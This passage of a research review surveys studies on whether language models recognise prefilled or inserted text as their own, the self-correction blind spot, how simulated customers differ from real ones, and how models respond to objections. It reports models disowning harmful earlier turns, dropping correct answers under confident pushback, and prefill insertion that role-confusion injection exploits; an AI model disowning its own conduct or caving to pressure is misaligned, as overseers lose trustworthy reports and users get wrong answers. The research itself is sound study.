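A model can also compare a text with what it was about to write. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each. The post-trained model's answers kept returning to a few topics, while the base model's varied much more. For requests like these, at least, a post-trained model has largely settled on a topic before it writes its first token, unlike the chatbot Shanahan and colleagues described, which settles on no object during twenty questions.

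The researchers then began the model's answer with a few words, such as "Haggis is", that the model itself had written when asked to describe haggis. Its continuation had low entropy when these words followed the original request and higher entropy when they followed the open request. This happened in all eight subject areas. The base model showed the reverse. The words came from the same model both times, so the entropy rose because they fit the conversation poorly.

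Llama could also report a prefill when asked. Asvin G. and Lindsey told it that there was a 50 per cent chance that somebody had written the start of its answer, and asked for a verdict at the end. A transformer stores intermediate results for every token and draws on them later, so to find out what the verdict depended on, they replaced the stored results for the open request with those for the request about haggis. If Llama had freely chosen another food, the swap could make it report a prefill that had never happened. This occurred in all eight subject areas, though not at every point where they tried the swap. In five areas where Llama reliably noticed a real prefill, swapping in the stored results for the matching request had the opposite effect, lowering the probability of "prefilled" from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

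The swap still worked when made after the answer was complete, just before the verdict, so the model appears to make this comparison only when it needs to give a verdict. Changing only the part of the internal state that tracks surprise and entropy did not change the verdict, while changing everything else reversed it. A model's lower entropy on its own text and its explicit report that somebody prefilled its answer therefore come from different mechanisms.

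Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found something similar in Claude models. He showed a model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and forced the answer to be a random word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. He then repeated the test with the internal pattern for "bread" added to the model's states before the forced word. This made the model more likely to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread. Adding the pattern only during the later question didn't have a similar effect. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

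These experiments come closest to showing that a model is sensitive to where text came from, because a plan normally causes the words that follow it. But the model can check only whether it would have written the words, not whether it did. It should accept a word someone else inserted as its own if the word fits the plan, and Lindsey could make it accept even a random word by planting a matching plan.

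An independent attempt failed to replicate another test in Lindsey's paper, which he calls the injected-thought test. Lindsey added a concept to a model's internal states and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Under the best conditions, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. The replication, on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, had no successes in 400 trials, but it used two concepts and a compressed version of the model. It did not include the forced-word experiment, and its failure is only weak evidence about that experiment because the two tests worked best at different layers in Opus 4.1. The forced-word experiment worked best slightly over halfway through the network, and the injected-thought test about two-thirds of the way through. The smaller Llama-3.1-70B could also report prefills in Asvin G. and Lindsey's experiment. Still, the failed replication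 is a good reason not to assume that Lindsey's findings in Claude hold for every large post-trained model.

### Asking models whether they wrote it

When researchers show models a text outside its original conversation and ask who wrote it, the results conflict. Lindsey notes that one earlier group found some ability to pick out a model's own text, while another found that models simply chose whichever answer seemed best. *Know Thyself* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 1,000 texts at each of two lengths, 100 from each model. Asked whether they had written each text, the models were right on average 82.1 per cent of the time for texts of about 100 words and 72.3 per cent for texts of about 500, below the 90 per cent they would have scored by always saying no. When they had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right between 10 and 11 per cent of the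 time, about what guessing would give.

In 97.7 per cent of their choices for the longer texts, the models named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40 per cent of the texts. Their reasoning often linked good writing with those two families. In one case, GPT-5 leaned toward "no" because claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". A denial can therefore reflect caution or modesty as well as a failure to recognise the text, so measuring entropy has an advantage over asking the model.

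In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) obtained much better results from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with one-sentence summaries of news articles. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own summaries, and close to zero for those by people. But in two cases its answers followed the style of the summaries rather than their actual origin. It was similarly confident that it had written the base model's summaries, and it stopped claiming its own when they were sampled with so much randomness that they no longer resembled its usual writing.

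Familiarity can't be the whole explanation either. Llama has memorised famous passages, such as lines from Shakespeare, and so predicts them with very low entropy, yet it correctly identified them as text it had not written.

Asvin G. also had the model write summaries in 22 roles. As the ordinary assistant, Llama then claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of only 0.05, although the same weights had produced both. When it judged texts in a role, its answers could be lopsided. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with only 0.30. For the roles furthest from the assistant, the best predictor of these claims was

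$$\Delta H=H_{\text{assistant}}(\text{text})-H_{\text{role}}(\text{text})$$

This measure is how much more certain the model is about the text when it reads in the role than when it reads as the assistant. Comparing the role with whoever had actually written the text worked less well. Asvin G. suggests that the model implicitly weighs whether the role or the default assistant produced the text. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model. If the result holds more widely, a model treats text as its own mostly when it is written in the assistant's manner. It would then treat a refusal it had written in a customer's voice as somebody else's. That might be part of why the agents in Young's and Dwyer's reports acted on messages they had written themselves, although nobody has tested this.

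### Newer models and longer tasks

Asvin G. and Lindsey warn that their comparisons used rather simple prompts and models well behind the frontier. They also didn't study agents, which constantly alternate between their own output and outside text such as files and search results. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) address some of these gaps in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They chose harmless preferences that a model expressed consistently, such as for independent computer games over blockbusters. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite preference into the model's turn, and later asked the model whether someone else had written part of its earlier output.

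Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on where the text was inserted, and never flagged its own text. The researchers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of insertions a model catches and the share of its own text it leaves unflagged. Catching 35 per cent with no false alarms gives a balanced accuracy of about 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Opus 4.5 caught 95 per cent of insertions into its reasoning when given a prompt designed to draw out the ability. Models called text foreign mainly because of a mismatch in style.

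Results from agent tasks were less consistent. Opus 4.5 was good at distinguishing its own coding sessions from other models' but close to chance on chat logs, and GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of the apparent skill came from hidden formatting tags that the testing software had mistakenly added to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and its answers changed substantially when the researchers removed them. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful sessions.

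Opus 4.5 also disowned 88 per cent of earlier turns in which the assistant had supposedly started doing something seriously harmful. Wang and colleagues had no genuine examples of the model behaving this way for comparison, so they couldn't tell how often it would have disowned its own misconduct. If a model disowns bad behaviour whether or not it wrote the text, its denials are weak evidence about where the text came from.

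### The same mistake under two labels

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, kept the words fixed and changed whose turn they stood in. In the simplest version, somebody asks what 1 + 1 is, and the answer 3 appears either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. The other two sets of problems contain errors in longer mathematical solutions. Tsui measured how often the model reached the right answer from each starting point, and defined the blind spot as

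$$1-\frac{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{error in the user's turn})}$$

On the simplest problems, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7 per cent of errors in the user's turn but 42.7 per cent of the same errors in its own, a blind spot of 57 per cent. Its blind spot averaged 41.4 per cent over the three sets, compared with 64.5 per cent for 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. The models plainly left many errors in their own turns that they could correct in the user's.

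This is a large effect of the label, but it isn't evidence that models are lenient toward their own work, because a person or another model wrote the mistakes in both conditions. Moving the mistake also changes the task. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply, where a correction is natural. When it is in the model's own reply, the turn may end right after it. Tsui can't separate the label from the position in this design, so he makes claims about conversational role, not authorship.

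Tsui also tested models on mistakes they had made and failed to correct. Tsui showed the same models these mistakes as if the user had made them, and the models corrected between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent, depending on the model and the problems. These figures are a lower bound on the errors a model could have caught, because it may not have known the right answer in the other cases. They are also much smaller than the 64.5 per cent from the controlled test, which Tsui describes as a property of that test's design and not an estimate of what happens in use.

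Inside two small models, from the Llama and Qwen families, Tsui found a direction that corresponds to conversational role. If $h_i$ is the model's internal state at the last token of error $i$, the direction is the average difference between the two placements over $N$ errors:

$$d=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{model's turn}}-h_i^{\text{user's turn}}\right)$$

Subtracting a multiple of $d$ while the model processes an error in its own turn makes its state more like the one it would have if the user had written the error. On school mathematics problems, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 1.9 to 25.8 per cent, while a random direction of the same length left it unchanged. At a stronger setting, the model occasionally wrote a new assistant label before the correction, as if its own words were a message to answer.

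So the label can have a large effect when the wording stays the same, but it may matter less when the wording suggests a different speaker. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models' internal representation of who is speaking depends more on the style of the text than on its label.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a correction, rarely appear in ordinary fine-tuning examples, while data written by reasoning models is full of them. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from such data reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent without any training, even though it barely moved the internal state along the role direction. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, and some did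 slightly better with errors in their own turn. It therefore seems that training produces the tendency to leave errors in the assistant's turn uncorrected, and can also remove it.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation instead. They describe how a small disturbance in the model's internal state changes from one step to the next with a matrix $J_t$, and multiply these matrices together over $T$ steps to get $F_T$. The spectral radius $\rho$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $F_T$. Disturbances eventually die out under repeated application of $F_T$ if $\rho$ is below 1. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho\ge1$, because its errors then persist. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" restores correction exactly when its relative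 effect on the internal state, $\kappa$, satisfies

$$\kappa>\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

This account has serious problems. When $\rho$ is 1 or more, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero or negative, so any word with an effect would meet the threshold. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge this, but their theory predicts a blind spot only in that range. They match the threshold to Tsui's result for "Wait" by setting $\rho$ to 0.95, where their theory predicts no blind spot. Their proof also derives the opposite of the inequality it then states. They treat an error in the model's turn as a disturbance of its internal state and an error in the user's turn as text, whereas Tsui inserted both as text.

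The reported estimates of $\rho$ are above 1 for two models with large blind spots and below 1 for two with small ones. But the first two learned from worked examples and the other two through reinforcement learning, so the difference in training could explain the pattern without the theory.

Tsui's results suggest that a customer's message can modestly affect an assistant even when it contains nothing new. Suppose the assistant says that a customer who paid 90 dollars and got 40 back is still owed 60. If she only waits, the assistant probably won't correct the mistake. If she copies the claim into her own message, the assistant is somewhat more likely to correct it, because the same words now appear in the user's turn. A test script that copied the claim would have the same effect.

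## What real people say that simulated people do not

If a model could write everything a customer writes, a developer could produce the same text without a live customer. Researchers can test how close models come by comparing what people and user simulators write in the same conversations.

### People and models on the same tasks

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulators on the 165 tasks of $\tau$-bench. This benchmark tests customer service assistants for airlines and shops, and a language model normally plays the customer. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and gives the assistant a database and company rules. The people and the simulators all dealt with the same assistant, which ran on GPT-5.2.

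Their index averages six scores out of 100. Four of them cover behaviour: the customer's style ($D_1$), how much information she gives and how early ($D_2$), how she expresses doubt and asks questions ($D_3$), and how she reacts when something goes wrong ($D_4$). Software counts particular words and patterns in the customers' messages. If a pattern has frequency $M$ among simulated customers and $H$ among people, its score is

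$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages and people were polite in 15.3 per cent of theirs, which gives a score of 48. The fifth score depends on the calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap, over tasks grouped by difficulty, between the assistant's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people. The sixth (Eval) measures how closely the model's ratings of the conversations match people's ratings. The index is then

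$$\tfrac16\big(D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100\,(1-\text{ECE})+\text{Eval}\big)$$

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Three separate groups of people completed the tasks, and they scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

Most of that 16.7-point gap has little to do with refusing. Style accounts for about 7 points and the ratings for nearly 4, while reactions to trouble account for only 1. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 87.6 on reactions, against 93.5 for people, but many simulators did much worse (Claude Opus 4 scored 44.9). The score is also crude because it counts angry words and changes of plan anywhere in a conversation, so it can't measure how a customer responds to a particular mistake.

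In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person who played him gave his name and postcode as a fragment, later wrote "I am not sure" when the assistant asked which order he meant, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the request for details in full sentences, added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In another task, the assistant found the wrong booking. The person answered "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help, and told the assistant to go ahead and add three bags to the booking in question. Across all tasks, GPT-4o proposed a different course in 19.1 per cent of its messages. People did so in 8.4 per cent of theirs, and more often blamed the assistant.

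Simulated customers also made the assistant look better. It completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with general-purpose simulators. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations, it scored the assistant higher than people did, by 55 per cent of the scale for human-likeness and 18 per cent for overall performance.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. The index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but it fell from 74.7 for Google's older Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for its much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Post-training could explain this, because it teaches a model to be clearer, more patient and more helpful than customers often are.

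### Errors that depend on who the customer is

A simulator can be more wrong about some people than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how often an assistant succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. Both the assistant and the simulator ran on GPT-4o.

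The assistant's success rate with American participants differed from its rate with the simulator by an average of 15.1 percentage points per difficulty level. With people, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time with the simulator. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates assistants on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately difficult ones.

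Part of this pattern probably comes from how the tasks were chosen. An assistant that completes a task 30 per cent of the time will still fail all five attempts about one time in six. Some tasks at the bottom level were therefore easier than they looked, and the assistant would have done better on them in a second round with the same simulator. Averaged over all six levels, its success rate was 50 per cent with the simulator, by design, and 45.2 per cent with Americans, a much smaller difference.

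The comparison between groups of people doesn't have this problem, because every group had the same tasks and the same simulated results. The average gap was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The assistant also completed fewer tasks for the second group, 39.4 per cent compared with 50.6 per cent for the first. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the gap was 18.9 points in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya.

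The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind to see who had caused the failure. They blamed the customer alone in 62.2 per cent of the conversations with people and 40.0 per cent of the simulated ones. People misunderstood the task or did only part of it. An assistant has to deal with a live customer's mistakes as much as her objections, and the simulated customers made fewer mistakes.

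### Leaving without a word

Real people also stop replying. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) took real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with chatbots, and asked models to write the user's second message or indicate that the user wouldn't send one. Their first experiment covered nine models, 46 prompts and 2,000 conversations, and a later one paired 100,000 real conversations with simulated versions.

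About 62 per cent of the users in the first experiment never sent a second message. The simulators sent one between 87.1 and 98.6 per cent of the time, and they continued about as often whether or not the real user had stopped. The simulators scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on a measure that combines missed endings with false ones, where 1 is perfect. A coin toss would have scored 0.55. Twelve of the researchers scored 0.60 on the same task, so it was hard for people too.

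When the conversation did continue, the researchers were no better than the models at matching the real user's vocabulary, meaning or style, though they were better at matching sentence structure. This seriously limits what such studies can establish about real interlocutors, because much of what a particular person writes next is unpredictable to anyone else, human or model. The simulators did best with users who, like models, wrote politely and made few typing errors.

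Many of the users who left had presumably got what they wanted, so their silence wasn't a refusal. But silence limits an assistant in a way that no message can, because even "I'm leaving" gives the assistant another turn in which to raise its offer. If the customer just closes the window, the software never runs the model again, and no text about her departure enters the context.

### Customers spending their own money

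The participants in the $\tau$-bench studies were instructed to play customers who wanted a refund or a flight, and none of them had a real account to close. Chen (2026) argues in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that such studies can't measure whether a simulator decides as people do, because someone who has been told what to want never really decides against it.

Chen used sales conversations between an assistant and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for a match for an adult child. The full set has 2,790 conversations, of which 793 ended in a payment. At three points in each of 374 conversations, a model read the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model placed the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

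Parents who never paid resisted in 25.1 per cent of their messages and considered buying in 21.9 per cent. In the messages the simulator generated in their place, the figures were 13.5 and 40.1 per cent. Where one parent had written "Busy", the simulator generated a question about the price. For parents who did pay, the simulator's average position on the scale was nearly right. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered buying 75.2 per cent of the time, compared with 45.3 per cent for real ones, so a developer who trained a sales assistant on the simulator would reward it for pressure that works less well on people.

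Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, curt or impatient. Its average error almost disappeared, but it now seemed slightly keener than the parents who never paid (by 0.10 of a step) and more reluctant than those who did (by 0.19). Chen takes this as proof that prompting only moves the error from one group to the other.

That conclusion doesn't follow. The simulator was given the conversation and the parent's profile, but not whether the parent eventually paid. Even a simulator that resisted in the right share of such conversations would seem too keen compared with the people who later declined and too reluctant compared with those who later paid, because those people had reasons that were not yet in the text. Weighted by the shares of buyers and non-buyers in the company's data, the instructed simulator's error is about 0.02 of a step, down from 0.31. Chen's results are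 good evidence that simulated customers are too interested by default. The gaps that remain after the instruction may reflect the part of a customer's decision that nobody could have predicted from the conversation, and her reply is informative because it reveals that part.

### Whether newer simulators are closer to people

Newer general-purpose models do not seem to have closed the gap. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash play the customers in $\tau$-bench. An assistant running on GPT-5.5 succeeded 82.4 to 84.4 per cent of the time with these simulated customers, and the paper gives 63.6 per cent for real customers. Zhou and colleagues had obtained the same figure for people with an assistant running on the older GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, some of the difference comes from a better assistant and not from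 easier customers.

The claim that simulators are too agreeable may no longer be true in general. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) collected WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Five recent models then wrote the user's next message. A message counted as pushback if it doubted or rejected what the assistant had written, or insisted on the user's position.

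| Who wrote the reply | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Four of the five simulators pushed back more than real people did. Luna, the main simulator in the study, pushed back equally often whether the assistant had agreed or disagreed with it. Its pushback depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant agreed with it, Luna objected 16.2 per cent of the time if a judging model considered the assistant's position correct and 58.1 per cent of the time if not. Real users objected 7.2 and 12.2 per cent of the time in the same two cases.

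In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees an object cross the horizon. The real user then repeated the argument. Luna, writing in the user's place, explained why the argument fails, even though it was supposed to share the user's belief.

An objection like Luna's may be sound, but it reflects a language model's knowledge rather than what this user thinks or wants. If the assistant runs on a similar model, it may already have had that knowledge. Huang's figures are somewhat uncertain, since a model from the same family as Luna judged the replies and the Claude simulators had only 200 conversations. Luna's failing also isn't common to all simulators, since the Claude models' sensitivity to disagreement was fairly close to people's, though two of them objected far too often.

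Prompts have had mixed success in making simulators more realistic. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, and its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. In *AutoSim* (2026), a simulated search user wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. A program could easily tell simulated sessions from real ones with every prompt the researchers tried, and only changing the model's weights closed the gap.

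Training simulators on human conversations makes them more realistic. *TRACER* (2026) reports that a trained customer service simulator reveals its problem gradually, as customers do, while general models reveal too much at once. With every trained simulator that Phan and colleagues tested, the assistant's success rate was within 10.3 points of its rate with people. *OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with the $\tau$-bench comparison, describes a small model trained on 21.4 million interactions. The model scored 93.2 on reactions to trouble, compared with 93.5 for people, but its overall index was slightly below DeepSeek-V3.1's.

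A simulator can match real users on average while missing much of the range of their behavior. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with people on coding and writing tasks. The simulators left out things that real users do and added things that real users rarely do. Combining two simulators that behaved differently came closer to the real range than using either alone.

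### A model that meets only itself

Two copies of a model talking to each other have the same information unless somebody has given them different instructions or documents. This matters for debate, in which several copies answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li proved that, under their assumptions, debate alone does not raise the expected accuracy of the answers.

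A simplified version shows why. Suppose a copy has a probability $p$ of giving the right answer, and holds to it as firmly as if it had already seen $w$ answers. It reads $n$ answers from other copies, $k$ of them right, and counts each as one more piece of evidence. Its new probability is

$$p'=\frac{wp+k}{w+n}$$

The others are copies, so each of them is also right with probability $p$. On average $k=np$, and therefore

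$$E[p']=\frac{wp+np}{w+n}=p$$

With $p=0.6$ and $w=2$, reading one right answer raises the probability to 0.73 and reading one wrong answer lowers it to 0.40. Right answers come up 60 per cent of the time, so the average stays at 0.6. If the other party were right 90 per cent of the time, perhaps because she could see a document that the model couldn't, the average would rise to 0.7.

In Choi, Zhu and Li's experiments, a simple majority vote among the copies produced most of the improvement usually credited to debate. But the proof assumes that the copies count answers without judging the arguments for them. A copy that recognises a flaw in another copy's reasoning could gain from debate even though they share the same weights, much as a person can find her own mistake by rereading.

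Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), a report on the models' behaviour and safety, describes conversations in which copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other with few instructions. The conversations usually drifted to consciousness and the copies' own existence, then to effusive thanks and spiritual themes. By 30 turns, many of the copies were exchanging emoji or almost empty messages.

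The drift may happen because both copies have the same slight preferences. If one copy's message is a little warmer than the last, the other tends to answer in the same tone, and nothing in the conversation counteracts this. Most people would probably have got bored or asked for something else. Huang found that real users changed the subject in 6 to 10 per cent of their replies and simulated users never did, though the simulators' prompt probably discouraged it. A person may not be needed to stop the drift, because a different model, or a copy with a task to finish, might also have stopped it.

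### If a simulator were perfect

Current models don't reliably reproduce the objections, mistakes and silences of real people, so a live customer gives an assistant input that a model playing her would not have written. This seems to result from how developers train models, and results from trained simulators suggest that much of the difference could disappear.

How much would disappear depends on what the simulator predicts perfectly. One that matched customers in general would turn down 40 dollars as often as they do. But the assistant could not learn from that simulator's "no" whether one particular customer will accept, just as it could not learn this from the refusal its own model generated in the refund calculation. To replace her in that conversation, a simulator would also need her private reasons, such as what a rival company had offered her.

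If a simulated user wrote whatever the real person would have written, and nothing when she would have left, its replies would carry the same information as hers and limit the assistant's next message in the same way. This is compatible with the view that a reply constrains the model because the model did not write it, since that view does not require the other party to be a person. The failures of current simulators support the view, because they are cases where text from outside differs from what a model would have supplied.

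Differences between what real and simulated people say don't support the view that only someone to whom the speaker is accountable can resist. A perfect simulator of a customer would write "No, I am closing my account" at the right moment, but it would have no account, and the company would owe it nothing if the assistant broke its offer. On this view, the simulator's refusal would not be resistance in the way a real customer's would, and comparing the two texts could not reveal the difference.

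A defender of that view could go further and claim that people refuse as they do because they have something to lose, and that a simulator with nothing to lose will never quite match them. This is a prediction about text, so evidence could show it to be false. The near-perfect score for reactions in *OdysSim* counts slightly against it, but the people in that comparison were playing customers and had nothing to lose either.

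## What models do when the other party objects or refuses

An assistant that is open to correction should change a wrong offer when a customer objects and keep a right one, so testers have to measure both. If an experiment reports only how often models change their answers after an objection, a model with good judgment can get the same score as one that gives in to every objection.

### Objections to wrong answers and to right ones

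Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, whether 9791 is prime. It is, but the chatbot answered no, and as proof it multiplied 97 by 101, which gives 9797. When they asked "Are you sure?", it apologised and confirmed that 9791 is prime. When they asked whether it was sure now, it apologised again and went back to its first answer, with the same irrelevant multiplication. Neither question contained a reason, and Pütz and Esposito conclude that the chatbot followed the direction each question implied. If they had stopped after the first question, the chatbot would have seemed to accept a correction.

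They also told the chatbot that someone had dropped a violin on a bottle "and it broke". The chatbot interpreted "it" as the violin. When they then mentioned small pieces of glass, the chatbot gave advice about broken glass without acknowledging that it had misread the first message.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a few conversations are weak evidence. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) measured how several newer models, including GPT-4.1 Nano, respond when a user rebuts their answer. The study's correction rate is $F_i-F_c$, where $F_i$ is the share of incorrect answers that a model gives up after a rebuttal and $F_c$ is the share of correct ones. In every setting, the models gave up correct answers less often than incorrect ones. But when the rebuttal was casual and confident, which was the most persuasive wording, they gave up their answers 84.5 per cent of the time, and the correction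 rate was only 17.1 percentage points.

Those two figures limit how many correct answers the models could have kept. The overall rate must lie between $F_c$ and $F_i$, which are 17.1 points apart, so the models gave up at least 67.4 per cent of their correct answers ($F_c$). If half of the first answers were correct, the models gave up about 76 per cent of their correct answers and 93 per cent of their incorrect ones.

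Whether such objections help depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the model's first answer is correct with probability $q$, and that users object to every answer. Its accuracy afterwards is

$$A=q(1-F_c)+(1-q)F_i$$

This is higher than $q$ only if $(1-q)F_i>qF_c$. To improve, a model that starts out right 75 per cent of the time would have to drop incorrect answers at more than three times the rate it drops correct ones. If it dropped 76 per cent of its correct answers and 93 per cent of its incorrect ones, its accuracy would fall from 75 to 41 per cent.

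The models corrected their answers more often when a rebuttal gave its full reasoning than when it gave a shortened version or only stated a different answer. When the models conceded, the rebuttal's reasoning was on average better than their own. So they responded to both the quality of an objection and the confidence behind it, and confidence was nearly as effective for bad objections as for good ones.

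Abandoned answers are hard to count because a model that stops defending an answer may not have abandoned it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested eight models with several wordings of each kind of pushback. With one wording, the models were counted as abandoning their answers 0.9 per cent of the time. With others, which left out a request to reconsider, the rate was 25 to 30 per cent. But when a user claimed that a model's friends disagreed with it, the model often replied that it had no friends. On regrading, 50 to 99 per cent of the apparent abandonments, depending on the model, turned out to be rejections of the user's premise. The number of outright switches to another answer did not change.

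How far an assistant ought to move also depends on what an objection reveals. In Huang's conversations, real users whom the assistant had challenged pushed back 19.3 per cent of the time when a judging model considered the assistant correct and 23.8 per cent when it considered the assistant incorrect. Suppose an assistant is 75 per cent sure of its position before a real user objects. Taking only the fact of the objection into account, its confidence should become

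$$\frac{0.75\times0.193}{0.75\times0.193+0.25\times0.238}\approx0.71$$

With GPT-6 Luna as the simulated user, the pushback rates were 21.1 and 48.8 per cent, so the assistant's confidence should fall to 56 per cent after an objection. The estimate for real users is uncertain because a different judging model found a bigger difference on a smaller sample (14 and 27 per cent), which would put the assistant's confidence at 61 per cent. On either estimate, an assistant that learned from Luna how much weight to give an objection would concede too readily to real people.

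A customer's bare "no" is weak evidence about whether her parcel arrived, but much stronger evidence about whether she will accept 40 dollars, because that is her decision. To respond well to refusals, an assistant has to treat the same word differently depending on what is in dispute.

### Advice from a model that did not exist

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) separated a model's attachment to its own answer from its response to disagreement. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave each. In a second message, they told it that another model, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 per cent, had answered the same question, and Gemma could then keep or change its answer.

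The other model was fictional, and the researchers chose whether its answer would agree with Gemma's, disagree or be blank. In half of the conditions Gemma could see its own first answer, and in the other half it saw "xx" instead. Nobody could run this experiment on people, because they would remember their first answers.

When the advice opposed its first answer, Gemma changed its mind 85.0 per cent of the time if that answer was hidden and 39.2 per cent of the time if it was visible. To work out how much it should have changed, write $p$ for its confidence in its first answer and $a$ for the adviser's accuracy. After opposing advice, an ideal reasoner's confidence would be

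$$p'=\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)a}$$

This falls below one half exactly when $p$ is less than $a$. An ideal reasoner therefore switches only if the adviser is more reliable than its own first answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched much more readily than an ideal reasoner would.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | An ideal reasoner switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
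|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with an accuracy of 50 per cent is guessing, so its disagreement is no reason to change an answer. When such an adviser disagreed, Gemma still usually changed its answer unless it was more than 77 per cent confident. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far.

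By contrast, seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence by 0.21 on the scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city. When its answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed its answer. In the condition most like an ordinary conversation, with a visible answer and an opposing adviser, the two errors nearly cancelled out, and Gemma was only slightly overconfident. A model can therefore seem to give objections about the right weight while giving too much weight to both the objection and its own earlier answer.

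The attachment disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer had come from a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2 per cent of the time, compared with 31.3 per cent when the answer was hidden. By Ortega and colleagues' argument, the model should do nearly the reverse, because another model's answer can be new evidence, whereas Gemma's own answer mostly repeats what it could work out again from the question. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model uses its earlier answer as a stand-in for the evidence that led to it.

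In another experiment, the researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly, and sometimes replaced its answer with a wrong one. Gemma changed wrong answers 74.5 per cent of the time and right ones 8.8 per cent, averaged over the different kinds of advice. So it can tell right answers from wrong ones when it knows the subject. But it kept about a quarter of the planted errors, which fits Tsui's finding that models often leave mistakes in their own turns uncorrected.

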